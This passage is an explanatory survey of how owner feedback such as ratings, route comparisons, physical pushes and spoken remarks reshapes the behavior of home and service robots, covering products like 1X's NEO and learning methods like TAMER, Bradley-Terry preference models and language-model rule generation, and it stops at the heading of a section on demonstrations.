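# How Owner Feedback Shapes the Behavior of Consumer and Service Robots

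## Robots that learn from their owners, and the people around them

A service robot does useful tasks for people outside industrial production, at home or in places such as hotels and shops. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) count around five million car-factory robots, most of which repeat one job until an engineer reprograms them. A household robot, by contrast, increasingly changes during use, because its owner tells it to stay out of the bedroom, gives last night's cleaning one star, pushes its arm away from a shelf or shows it how to fold a towel. Owner feedback is any rating, comparison, correction, instruction or demonstration from the owner that changes how the robot later behaves.

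It makes sense to let owners teach their robots, because homes differ too much for a factory to settle everything in advance. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, an essay from late 2025, takes an example from a blog post by Khurram Javed. Every household has some dishes that a dishwasher would ruin, but which dishes these are varies between homes and changes over time, so someone who lives there has to tell the robot. But feedback can also change how fast a robot moves, how close it passes to people and what it carries past them. When such a change unintentionally raises the risk of injury or other harm, the result is unsafe personalization. The owner usually wants something ordinary and is not misusing the machine.

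### The machines

Familiar robots such as vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers each do one job, and their owners shape their behavior mostly through schedules, maps and forbidden zones.

Companion robots talk with people, give them reminders and keep them company. Paro, a robotic seal, is popular with older people who have dementia, and ElliQ is a swiveling tabletop robot for elderly people. In November 2026, the Las Vegas company Realbotix was taking pre-orders for a newer type, an armless humanoid torso priced under $12,000 (Thompson, 2026, *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000*). A companion without arms can do little physical damage, but it can still give bad advice or a wrong reminder.

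Assistive arms help people who cannot easily reach for things, hold them or feed themselves. Some attach to a wheelchair, and others are mounted on a wheeled base, as in Hello Robot's Stretch robots. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a Stretch 4 that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is testing in the New Hampshire apartment of Brenda and Brian Marquis. The robot rolls out of the hallway several times a day to play exercise videos for Brian, who has a brain injury and dementia, and to remind him to eat lunch or drink water.

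Delivery and hotel robots carry food, parcels or towels along pavements and corridors, where they meet many people who neither own them nor expect them. Home humanoids have a head, two arms and usually two legs, and their makers want them to do almost any chore. They attract the most attention, and an owner could change their behavior in the most ways.

### What is on sale at the end of 2026

Robot vacuums and mowers are ordinary purchases, but most humanoids for the home have been ordered or promised rather than delivered. The best-known is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. The company opened pre-orders on October 28, 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with first deliveries in the United States planned for 2026 (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). Heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* later reported that a factory in Hayward,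 California, was producing the robots, that private customers would get their first ones by the end of the year, and that by 1X's account the first year's 10,000 units had sold out in five days. Since 1X asks for a refundable deposit of $200, those orders are better evidence of interest than of robots in use. In early November 2026, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming". By then, some 1X employees were using a rejected NEO head, without its body, to run the television.

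Other companies are no further along. Figure, an American rival, presented its Figure 03 in late 2025 as a robot designed for homes. Tesla has moved customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid to late 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, attributes the delay to problems with hands, durability and AI. A San Francisco startup sells a cheaper robot, the Nori A3, for $1,688. Ghoshal (2026), in *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*, describes it as a customizable robot that learns tasks, and says the second batch is 100 units.

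Overall counts of humanoids vary widely. Rachman and colleagues cite about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. The research firm Counterpoint, whose figures appear in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, counted just over 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and just over 38,000 in the first three quarters. If both sources count the same kind of machine, the projection looks high, because meeting it would take nearly three times as many robots in the fourth quarter as in the third. Most of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and other public venues, and very little came from homes.

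### How much the robots do on their own

1X promises on its *NEO Home Robot* page that the robot works autonomously by default. For a chore that NEO does not know, the owner can schedule a session with a "1X Expert", an employee who guides the robot as a remote operator. A remote operator controls or supervises a robot from a distance, usually for the manufacturer. Sandoval (2026), in *Humanoid home robots are on the market*, reports that the operator wears a virtual reality headset and sees what the robot sees, while 1X records the session for later training. When NEO launched, Fortune (2025) described a larger role for the operator, who would do the chores during cleaning sessions that customers booked in an app.

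It is hard to say which description will better fit the first customers' robots. 1X promised modest functions from the first day, such as opening the door to guests, fetching items and turning off the lights at night. Notebookcheck pointed out that the company had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch. A reviewer's video from the time of the launch included a five-minute attempt to load three items into a dishwasher. That was over a year ago, and 1X announced a software update in February 2026 that it said would reduce human involvement, so the robots probably need less human help now.

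Tau Robotics began sending humanoids to clean for selected applicants in San Francisco in July 2026, at $30 an hour, and the service was still a pilot in early December. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, said in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid on its own, and that a person operates the robot from a central location with help from AI. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that the company usually sends two robots to a home, with a person steering each. Tau's customers are in effect hiring remote cleaners. Koch thinks vacuuming already works well and wiping a kitchen counter is "pretty doable". Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley engineering professor with 40 years in the field, told ABC News he would be very surprised if the robots did anything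 close to a useful job of cleaning a house.

Part of the difficulty is that a home robot must perform a great many small actions reliably. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. Sandoval reports that the International Federation of Robotics thinks useful and widely accepted home androids may be 20 years away, while Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, now expects robots in daily life within five to ten years. Tan says that three years ago he would have answered "Probably not in my lifetime". The shorter forecast seems the better guide to where the field is heading, but under either forecast, few homes will have an autonomous housekeeper this winter.

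### Customization, adaptation and personalization

A robot's behavior can come to suit its owner in several ways, and the differences matter for working out who caused a change. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) sorts these ways by who starts the change, how it happens, and how far it reaches over time.

In customization, the owner directly adjusts a fixed set of parameters, such as the robot's voice, how often notifications arrive, or whether it uses speech or text. These settings stay the same until the owner changes them again. This makes customization fairly transparent, but it requires some effort and know-how.

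In adaptation, the robot initiates a change in its behavior in response to the situation, such as lowering its voice in a noisy room or turning to face whoever is speaking. It doesn't need a lasting model of any individual and may rely on rules or on data about people in general, so it can work smoothly but still suit a particular person poorly.

The robot also initiates personalization, but bases it on what it has inferred about one specific person. It keeps a *user model*, a stored representation of that person's preferences, traits and habits that changes over time, and adjusts its behavior to that model. Andriella and colleagues give the example of an assistive robot that shifts its reminders to match an older adult's daily routine. When data is limited, the model can rely on stereotypes.

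Customization and personalization can be seen as regions on a continuum, and real products mix them. Suppose an owner says "be quieter in the evening". If the robot lowers its volume setting, that is customization. If it also infers that this person dislikes noise and stops vacuuming after dinner, it has begun to personalize. The owner may not know about the second change. For questions of safety, it is more practical to define personalization slightly more broadly, as any lasting change in a robot's behavior based on a model or record of a particular person. This definition includes stored requests as well as inferences.

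Personalization deepens with time. A hotel robot that meets a guest once can adapt but has little chance to build a model of that guest, whereas a home robot sees the same few people every day for years. Andriella and colleagues note that robots carry an added risk of physical harm because they can act on their surroundings. However, physical injury from personalization is not among the five risks they analyze, which are erosion of autonomy, biased user models, dehumanization, manipulation and loss of privacy. They also suspect that researchers in human-robot interaction have looked harder for benefits than for risks.

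### What feedback changes inside the robot

The *policy* is the learned part of the robot that turns sensor data, such as camera images and joint positions, into the next movement of the wheels, arm or fingers. In many new robots the policy is a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes in images and an instruction in ordinary words, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs motor commands. Engineers train it on many recorded examples of robots doing tasks, often with people steering the robots.

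A *reward function* gives each behavior a numerical score for how good it is, and the robot tries to maximize that score. The designer of a hotel robot might award ten points for delivering a towel and subtract one for every minute in the corridor and fifty for touching a guest. Training by trial and error then favors whatever behavior earns the most points in total. Some robots have no explicit reward function and instead learn by imitating demonstrations.

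Policy, memory and settings do not change at every moment. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of robots that go on learning after deployment, separate two loops that run at different speeds. In the fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, the robot senses and acts with everything it has learned held fixed. If *x* is what it senses and π is its policy, its action is

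*a* = π(*x*)

and the cycle begins again. In the slow loop, which takes hours to months, accumulated experience alters the robot itself. Write *s* for its whole current state, including policy and memory, *e* for the experience it has gathered, and *E* for the procedure that does the updating. Leaving out a term for tuning that procedure, the new state is

*s*(new) = *E*(*s*(old), *e*)

and the fast loop then runs with the new state until the next change.

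Suppose someone shouts "stop!" as a robot nears a doorway. If the robot halts but later behaves exactly as before, the command affected only the fast loop. If it also keeps farther from that doorway from then on, the command has passed through the slow loop too and become an *update*. An update is any lasting change to the robot's policy, memory or settings after sale, whether the owner, the robot or the manufacturer makes it. A *safety limit* is a bound on speed, force, distance or permitted action that owner feedback cannot change.

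The slow loop is often less direct than the word "learning" suggests. Nguyen and colleagues find that most humanoid systems run a fixed policy that engineers trained before deployment, so an owner's remark may only be saved to a memory file. 1X, for instance, advertises a memory that lets NEO recall past conversations and adapt its responses, and promises new abilities with each software update. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* describes a more direct route, in which the owner teaches the robot using a headset or a remote operator collects a handful of demonstrations in the home. It tentatively predicted that 1X would tune a separate model for each robot, at least at first. Separate models would keep a lesson in the home where someone taught it, while a shared model could spread it to thousands of others.

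### The people involved

The owner buys or rents the robot and normally has the most say over it. Other users, such as a partner or an older child, also give it instructions, and the robot may or may not distinguish their wishes from the owner's. Bystanders are people the robot can affect who are not teaching it, such as guests, small children, flatmates, visiting care workers and, when the robot works outdoors, passers-by. The same person can change roles within an afternoon.

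Outside the home, the manufacturer designs the robot, decides what feedback can change, and sends software updates. The remote operator takes control temporarily and may provide demonstrations that change how the robot behaves afterward.

The roles around a robot can be divided among several people and organizations. In the Marquis apartment, Brenda asked for help, and Brian follows most of the robot's prompts. A university laboratory runs the trial, and Hello Robot built the machine. A home care aide who came to the door would be a bystander. In a home that Tau cleans, the householder may direct the work but is the customer of a service.

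The running example is an imaginary home robot that carries hot drinks from the kitchen to its owner on the sofa. The drinks arrive safely, but the owner finds the robot slow and keeps asking it to go faster. Other people, including a small child, are sometimes in the room, and none of them has ever given the robot feedback.

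## Learning from ratings, comparisons and physical corrections

The owner on the sofa could react to a slow robot by pressing a thumbs-down button, watching it take two routes and choosing one, or taking hold of its arm. A learning program can turn any of these reactions into a change in the reward function. In the simplest methods, the reward is a sum of *features*, each multiplied by a *weight*. Features are measurable quantities such as speed, distance from the nearest person or tilt of the cup. Engineers usually choose the features in advance, and the owner's feedback sets the weights.

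### Ratings and late praise

A well-known early method for learning from ratings is TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people train game-playing programs with two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. A TAMER program predicts the rating that the person would give each possible action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. If *s* is the situation, *a* an action and *Ĥ* the predicted rating, the program chooses

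*a* = arg max *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*)

where "arg max" means the action that makes the prediction largest. When a real rating *h* arrives, the program calculates its error, *h* − *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*), and adjusts its weights to make the error smaller.

Suppose the drinks robot predicts a rating of 0.2 for crossing the room at its usual speed, and the owner rates the crossing −1. The error is −1.2, so the prediction for that speed drops. Once it falls below the prediction for a higher speed, the robot tries the higher speed. If the owner presses nothing, the predictions don't change, because the owner may be satisfied or may have stopped watching.

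Most programs that learn by trial and error estimate the sum of future rewards, but TAMER estimates only the next rating. Knox and Stone reasoned that a person who rates an action has already considered where it will lead. This makes learning much easier, but the robot accounts for later consequences only as well as the owner does when rating.

People also react late. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a simulated car must rock its way out of a valley, the program acted about every 150 milliseconds, too often for anyone to rate each action. Knox and Stone assumed that a rating referred to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. The program then divided the credit among recent actions in proportion to how much of the range each covered. If the key press came just as an action ended, that action got no credit, the one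 before it got 25%, and the two before that got 37.5% each.

Nine people used ratings to train Tetris programs, and nineteen used them to train Mountain Car programs. At least a quarter of each group could not program a computer. After two practice runs, the trainers' Tetris programs were clearing about 66 lines a game by their third game. The strongest automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they did not improve for at least their first hundred games. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program further. Human ratings therefore produced fast early learning but fairly low final performance. That may be the right tradeoff for a home, where a robot that learned slowly could spill hundreds of drinks.

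In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), Knox, Stone and Breazeal tried TAMER on Nexi, a wheeled robot that could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. The robot chose its action based on the distance and angle to an object that the trainer moved. Knox taught it five behaviors using only the +1 and −1 buttons on a presentation remote. One was to approach the object and stop about two feet away, as a person would in conversation. The first behavior took 27 minutes of active training, and the other four took between 5 and 10 minutes each. Knox co-invented TAMER, so an ordinary owner would probably need longer.

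Nearly all the failed sessions failed because what the trainer saw differed from what the robot registered. Nexi took a moment to start moving after choosing an action, so praise could be credited to the wrong action. The researchers lengthened each action to 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to reduce this problem. At other times the tracking cameras lost the object while the trainer kept rating, until the researchers added an alarm.

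Knox and colleagues allowed for feedback delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Nexi moved at only 7.5 centimeters a second, so it would travel between 1.5 and 6 centimeters in that time. A drinks robot moving at half a meter a second would travel between 10 and 40 centimeters. If the owner said "good" just as it reached the clear floor in front of the sofa, some of the credit could go to the way it had cut the corner of the coffee table.

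Knox and Stone also suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as behavior improves. If so, an owner who gave a certain speed a thumbs-up in the first week may no longer do so in the fourth, and an owner who keeps asking for more speed may not have a particular speed in mind.

### Comparisons and the weight on speed

It is hard to use a rating scale consistently, and three stars on a tired evening may not mean what three stars meant last week. With a comparison, the owner only has to watch the robot do something in two ways and pick one. To get from these choices to a reward function, engineers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person will choose behavior A over behavior B:

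P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*(A) − *R*(B))))

Here *R* is the reward, the weighted sum of features:

*R* = *w*(speed) × speed + *w*(clearance) × clearance + …

If behaviors A and B have the same reward, the probability that a person chooses A is one half. As the reward of A rises above that of B, this probability approaches 1 but never reaches it, because people sometimes press the wrong button or change their minds.

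Say the robot shows its owner two routes to the sofa that keep equally clear of people and furniture, and that differ only in speed, by one unit. The owner picks the faster one 9 times in 10. The clearance terms cancel, so the difference in reward is simply the weight on speed, *w*:

0.9 = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w*))

exp(−*w*) = 1/9

*w* = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The robot can now predict choices it has never offered. If two routes differ by half a unit of speed, the model gives a 75% chance that the owner will pick the faster one. If they differ by two units, the chance is almost 99%.

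The figure of 2.2 looks more precise than it is. If it comes from only ten answers, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval at roughly 0.1 to 4.3, so the owner might care a great deal about speed or hardly at all. Ninety choices out of a hundred would narrow the interval to about 1.5 to 2.9. And if the owner picked the faster route every time, the best-fitting weight would be infinite. Programs avoid this by starting with a *prior*, a spread of plausible weights, and updating it after each answer:

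P(*w* given the answers) ∝ P(*w*) × P(the answers given *w*)

The answers also contain no information about clearance, since both routes had the same amount. If the robot passes closer to somebody's knees to save time, a default setting or other feedback must determine how much clearance it gives up for each second saved.

### Choosing the next question

A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, so a robot that picks its questions at random would take up a lot of the owner's time. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem and the limits of the weighted sum.

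With a positive weight on speed, the reward always increases with speed, so the robot will go as fast as its other weights and its safety limits allow. An owner who would like the robot to be brisk but not alarming cannot express that through a single speed weight. Bıyık and colleagues replaced the sum with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function at every point and measures how uncertain each estimate is. This allows the reward to rise to a peak and fall again. Nearby points get similar values, so if the owner likes a speed of 0.6 meters a second, the model will predict that the owner also likes 0.65, but its estimate for 1.2 will remain uncertain.

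They also replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with a similar S-shaped curve from the normal distribution:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((*R*(A) − *R*(B)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise in the person's answers.

To choose a question, the robot estimates how much it would learn from the answer. It takes its present uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew the owner's reward function. For example, a robot might consider two kinds of owner equally likely, one who picks the faster route 90% of the time and one who picks the slower route 90% of the time. If it offers a fast route and a slow one, it cannot predict the answer, so its uncertainty is one bit. If it knew which kind of owner it had, 0.47 bits would remain, so it expects to learn 0.53 bits from the answer. If it offers two identical routes,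 the answer is just as hard to predict, but the owner is only guessing, so the robot learns nothing. Bıyık and colleagues proved that their formula gives identical options the lowest possible score, whereas some earlier methods could ask such useless questions.

Ten users then taught a Fetch robot, a wheeled base with one arm, to play a version of mini-golf. Each user privately gave eight targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about where the targets were and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. After 15 well-chosen questions, the Gaussian-process model predicted 74% of the users' answers to new questions. A weighted sum with 15 well-chosen questions and a Gaussian process with 15 random ones each predicted 62%. Users then watched the best shot each method had learned and rated it on a nine-point scale. The Gaussian process with well-chosen questions averaged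 6.9, the one with random questions 5.1 and the weighted sum 3.4.

The gap in the ratings matters more than the gap in prediction, which rests on five test questions per user. A weighted sum is always highest at an extreme speed or angle, so it could rarely hit a favorite target in the middle. The task suited the new method, but a preferred walking speed or distance from the sofa is also likely to lie in the middle. The method requires heavy computation when there are many features, and somebody still has to choose those features.

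### Comparisons that people can feel

Some of the most thorough work on comparisons concerns exoskeletons, powered frames worn on the legs. Wearers can tell whether one way of walking feels better than another, but they usually cannot name the setting they would like to change. Engineers don't know which setting to change either. *POLAR* (2022) describes the relationship between walking settings and comfort as poorly understood.

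In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019), three able-bodied people each tried 20 walks in the Atalante lower-body exoskeleton while a program searched for their preferred step length. After each walk, they compared it with others and could suggest an improvement. They then ranked walks without knowing the settings, and all three rankings matched the preferences the program had learned. This is a better test than asking people whether they are satisfied, because the participants could not simply approve the program's choices.

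A follow-up, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), extended the search to six settings at once, with six able-bodied volunteers who had never worn an exoskeleton. Each tried 30 walks, which gave at most 29 comparisons, and could repeat a walk before deciding. They could also answer "no preference", and the program then added nothing to its data. Without that option, people with no preference would have to choose a walk anyway, and the program would count the choice as a real preference.

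In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025), eight healthy people walked on a treadmill at 1.1 meters a second and compared pairs of assistance patterns from a hip exoskeleton. After each pair, they walked without assistance while they told the experimenter which pattern they preferred. The researchers had used a pilot study to make the trials short enough that participants would still remember the first pattern when they felt the second.

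These studies are good evidence that a few dozen comparisons can be enough to find a comfortable setting, but each involved only three to eight people, none of whom needed the machine to walk. An exoskeleton wearer also feels every consequence of a choice immediately, whereas the owner of the drinks robot judges it by how soon the tea arrives and does not feel it brush past someone else.

### Pushing the robot

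Most robot arms treat a person's push as a disturbance. Under *impedance control*, a common method, the arm behaves as if a spring tied it to its planned path. It gives way to the hand and returns to the path once the person lets go, so someone who dislikes the path has to keep pushing.

Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed in 2017 that the robot should treat a push as information about what the person wants. In their example, an arm carries a coffee mug too high above a table, and a person who fears that the mug will fall and break pushes the arm down. The robot then goes through four steps:

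1. It starts with the path that has the highest reward under its current weights.
2. It bends that path in the direction of the push, spreading the change smoothly over the rest of the movement. The result is its estimate of the path that the person wants.
3. It adds up the features along both paths and moves the weights by the difference.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and continues.

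If *F* stands for the total features along a path and α for the learning rate, which determines how strongly the robot reacts to a single push, the third step is

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + α × (*F*(bent path) − *F*(planned path))

Suppose the drinks robot's planned path scores 4 on distance from the owner, and the owner pushes the arm away so that the new path scores 6. With α at 0.1, the weight on distance rises by 0.2. The robot will then keep farther from the owner for the rest of the trip, including in places where nobody pushed it. Likewise, an arm that a person has pushed closer to one table will also move closer to the next.

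Ten people with technical backgrounds tried the method on a Kinova JACO2 arm that was carrying a cup. They had to teach it to hold the cup upright, carry it lower or keep it away from a laptop. Compared with impedance control, learning from the pushes significantly reduced the effort and time people spent pushing. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the robot understood them at 5.1 with learning and 1.7 with impedance control. Its predictability rating did not improve (4.7 with learning, 4.9 with impedance control). One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot would "fall into another mode". An owner can therefore be pleased with what a robot has learned but unable to predict what it will do next, which is a serious concern when it is carrying a hot drink.

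The method is also limited because it treats a push as a change in the shape of the path. Bajcsy and colleagues note that preferences about timing would need a different approach. In the running example, a push from behind would not teach the robot to hurry, although a thumbs-down or a comparison could.

A robot can also learn things from a push that the person did not mean to teach. An arm with seven joints is awkward to move by hand, and a person who pushes it down may also tilt the cup. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) compared a robot that updates every weight after a push with one that updates only the weight whose feature changed most. They first simulated a clumsy person who wanted the cup lower but kept pulling it toward their own body. This person had to correct the robot that updated every weight during 5.24 time steps on average, compared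 with 3.56 for the other, because it also learned to come closer and the person had to undo that.

The results were more mixed with twelve real participants. When both the tilt of the cup and its height were wrong, updating one weight at a time led to better final behavior. When only the height was wrong, this method protected the tilt, which had been right from the start, but the robot learned the height less accurately. Participants found that the robot learned fewer wrong things and that they had less to undo, but they did not push significantly less hard or for significantly less time. A home would be a harder test, since Losey and colleagues gave the robot only two or three features, all easy to understand.

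*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposes that a robot should learn less from a push when the owner's reason for pushing matches none of the robot's features. Owners are also unlikely to give only one kind of feedback. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes how to train one set of reward models on all three, in whatever order the person gives them. In simulations and a user study, this approach learned handling tasks more accurately than existing methods, particularly when the robot faced a new or unexpected objective.

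### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The methods above assume a short list of features and weights, which a vision-language-action model does not have. Teaching such a model a new task usually takes hundreds of expert demonstrations, which an owner cannot be expected to provide. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, a 2025 overview of his group's research, Bıyık argues for adapting these large models with the kinds of feedback that ordinary people can give. He acknowledges that a robot may need many more rounds of comparisons than of demonstrations, because each comparison carries so little information.

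One partial solution is to get more information from each reply. Bıyık's group has built an interface that lets people show how strongly they prefer one option, and a method that asks whether they would like more or less of a particular quality, such as speed. With the second method, the owner of the drinks robot could answer "faster", though the robot would still have to find out how much faster.

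Another part is to learn the reward without a list of features chosen by hand. Bıyık describes ReWiND, a system that estimates from video how far a robot has progressed with a task. To give the system examples of failure, the researchers played parts of successful recordings backward, so that a robot picking up a cup appeared to put it down. An hour of practice with these estimates made a two-armed robot's existing policy about five times as successful. However, progress is a narrow measure, and a system that can recognize a delivered drink may not detect how close the robot came to a child on the way.

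Researchers have also begun to address disagreement within a household. If the owner picks the faster route 9 times in 10 and a partner picks the slower one just as often, a program that pools their answers will find an even split and set the weight on speed to zero, which suits neither person. Bıyık's group models such answers as a mixture of several reward functions. This can separate the two preferences, but someone still has to decide which one the robot should follow when both people are in the room.

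Nguyen and colleagues find that researchers increasingly store changes made after deployment in small, removable modules and leave the main model unchanged. If an owner regrets asking for more speed, deleting a module should be easier than training the preference away.

The most consequential change may be that robots have started to learn from people who give no explicit feedback. Aliasghari and Nejat (2026), in *PARAssist*, for instance, infer what help a person wants from the tasks that the person does alone and those that they hand to the robot. Bıyık's group goes further with a method called MILE, which learns both from the moments when a person takes over and from the moments when they could have done so but did not. Leaving out some averaging, the model is

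P(the person intervenes) = Φ(*g* − *c*)

where *g* is how much better the person's own action would be than the robot's, and *c* is the effort of intervening. If the robot carries on and nobody steps in, it takes this as a sign that its behavior was acceptable.

How strongly silence indicates approval depends heavily on *c*, the effort of intervening. Suppose the robot's behavior is one unit worse than what the owner would have done. If intervening takes no effort, the owner will step in 84% of the time, and silence is fairly good evidence of approval. If having to get up from the sofa raises *c* to three units, the owner will step in about 2% of the time, and silence is almost no evidence of approval. A robot that assumed the 84% rate in a home where the rate was 2% would become steadily more confident in behavior that its owner disliked but didn't get up to correct. Bıyık's reading of silence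 also requires that the person is present and able to intervene, which a tired owner looking at a phone may not be.

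## Learning from spoken instructions, stored memories and demonstrations

An owner who wants tea sooner will usually say so. Talking takes little effort, and a spoken instruction can include a condition, such as "but not while the children are up", that a thumbs-down button can't express. To turn the instruction into a lasting change, a program has to work out what the owner meant, when the instruction applies and how long it should last. Robot designers increasingly use large language models for this.

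### From a remark to a rule

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) presents a system of this kind for people with paralysis. One of its examples is the remark "that scared me, it's too fast!" A program could translate this directly into a rule that the robot moves slowly whenever it approaches the user, but in pilot tests direct translation produced severe logical errors. It can also miss the reason behind a remark, since one person may want a slower robot because of limited movement and another to feel safe.

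The system therefore reasons about the user before it writes any rules. It starts with notes on the user's condition, a description of each phase of the task, a list of settings with their permitted values, and the user's remarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash goes through the phases in order and sorts the remarks into categories from a standard framework for occupational therapists. For each setting, it records a default value, any exceptions and the reasons for them. It then turns these records into decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that end in a setting. For the frightened user, the tree for speed might set it to low if the robot is approaching the user and to medium if it isn't.

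A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so the system repeats the process ten times and keeps the result that a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, scores highest. GPT-5.1 checks that every question concerns one observable fact, that "yes" and "no" have separate branches, and that every path ends in a permitted setting. If no result gets full marks, the system stops and flags the case for human review. The researchers also made 360 faulty versions of the trees, which GPT-5.1 scored with 97% accuracy.

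These checks cover only a tree's structure, and the second model is instructed to ignore the clinical logic. If the owner of the drinks robot complains that the tea takes too long, the resulting tree might test whether the robot is carrying a drink to the owner and, if so, set the speed to high. That tree would get full marks even though it doesn't test for a child sitting on the floor between the robot and the owner.

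Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis tested the approach. They watched videos of a Stretch 3 robot fetching objects in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen, then used a questionnaire, free comments and comparisons to express their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them. The questionnaire took 4 minutes and 10 seconds on average, and the free comments took 6 minutes and 16 seconds. A full set of comparisons would have required 153 choices, so the researchers stopped each person after 30 minutes, by which time they had made about 41.

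Participants found commenting less demanding than comparing on every measure of workload. Its advantage over the questionnaire was much smaller. Commenting took two minutes longer than the questionnaire, and participants rated it less mentally and physically demanding but slightly higher on average for effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute the higher averages to one participant who was exhausted from doing the comparisons just before. Exhaustive comparisons are also a weak baseline, since Bıyık's group learned useful preferences from 15 well-chosen questions. Shankar and colleagues argue that even well-chosen questions would tire these users too much, but they did not test this.

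Two experts traced all 42 inferred preferences into the trees and found no errors, participants largely agreed that the settings suited them, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe. But no robot ran the finished trees, and a remote operator had controlled the arm in the videos. The study is good evidence that a language model can turn a remark into a rule that the speaker recognizes, but weak evidence about how the rule would work in a busy kitchen.

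### Examples, habits and belongings

Owners often give examples instead of stating a rule. TidyBot, a tidying robot from 2023, used a language model to infer sorting rules from such examples, as Aliasghari and Nejat describe. If an owner says that the wine glasses and the vase go on the top shelf, the model might infer that fragile things go up high, and the robot would put a new glass bowl there too. But the same examples fit the rule that rarely used things go up high. The robot would learn which rule was right only when it put something in the wrong place.

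PARAssist, Aliasghari and Nejat's own system, infers preferences from which tasks a person does alone and which they hand to the robot. A small vision-language model describes what the person is doing every 2.5 seconds. A larger one then rates how much each task demands of the person on 15 criteria, such as reaching overhead, bending down and strength. From these ratings, the system estimates how likely the person is to want help with a new task. When a request is ambiguous, the larger model lists up to ten things the robot could do, and the system ranks them by

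overall score = relevance × preference

where relevance measures how well the task fits the situation and the person's recent activity. A task with a relevance of 0.9 and a preference of 0.4 scores 0.36, so it loses to one with 0.7 and 0.8, which scores 0.56.

Aliasghari and Nejat tested the request "help me with the laundry" after three different histories. If the person had previously asked for help with high objects, the robot most often offered to take a piece of clothing down from the top of the dryer. If they had avoided bending, it offered to pick up a sock, and if they had avoided heavy lifting, it offered to fetch the detergent. At least one of the top two suggestions was suitable in 29 of 30 trials. The robot took about a minute to respond, and a faster version that took just over 20 seconds succeeded in 25 of 30. The histories were also simpler than real ones, since each contained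 one obvious pattern, and the researchers have not yet run a user study.

PARAssist has two features that limit the damage from a wrong inference. The robot suggests a task and the person decides whether it should go ahead, so after a bad guess the person usually only has to say no. The preference model uses only the past seven days of activity, so old habits drop out of the model without anyone deleting them.

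A robot sometimes needs a fact rather than a preference, such as which of several cups belongs to the person who says "put my cup back". In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks for such facts through smart glasses while the wearer handles the object. It chooses a question by multiplying two scores, each from 0 to 2, for how relevant the answer is to what the person is doing and how useful it would be later. If the person answers "I only use this cup for water", the system links that person, that cup and water in a database called a *knowledge graph*, and keeps the word "only" with the link. An explicit correction replaces the earlier entry.

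Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 tried the system while tidying objects in a laboratory arranged like a home. In one round they chose what to teach the robot, in another it asked questions as they tidied, and in another it asked afterward. On a seven-point scale, they rated the burden of working out what the robot still needed to know at 4.7 when they led the teaching, 2.7 when the robot asked during the task and 2.9 when it asked afterward. Eleven people liked the questions during the task best, though some found them disruptive.

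Participants were less sure what the robot had learned. When it replied to an answer by saying only that it had remembered it, one person asked, "What did you remember?" Hu and colleagues recommend that the robot repeat the stored fact, check whether it describes one occasion or a lasting habit, and let people correct, undo or delete it. Checking this would help the drinks robot, whose owner might say "hurry up" only because a train leaves in ten minutes. Hu and colleagues did not measure whether the stored facts were correct, so their results concern people's experience of teaching the robot more than how well it learned.

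### Showing the robot what to do

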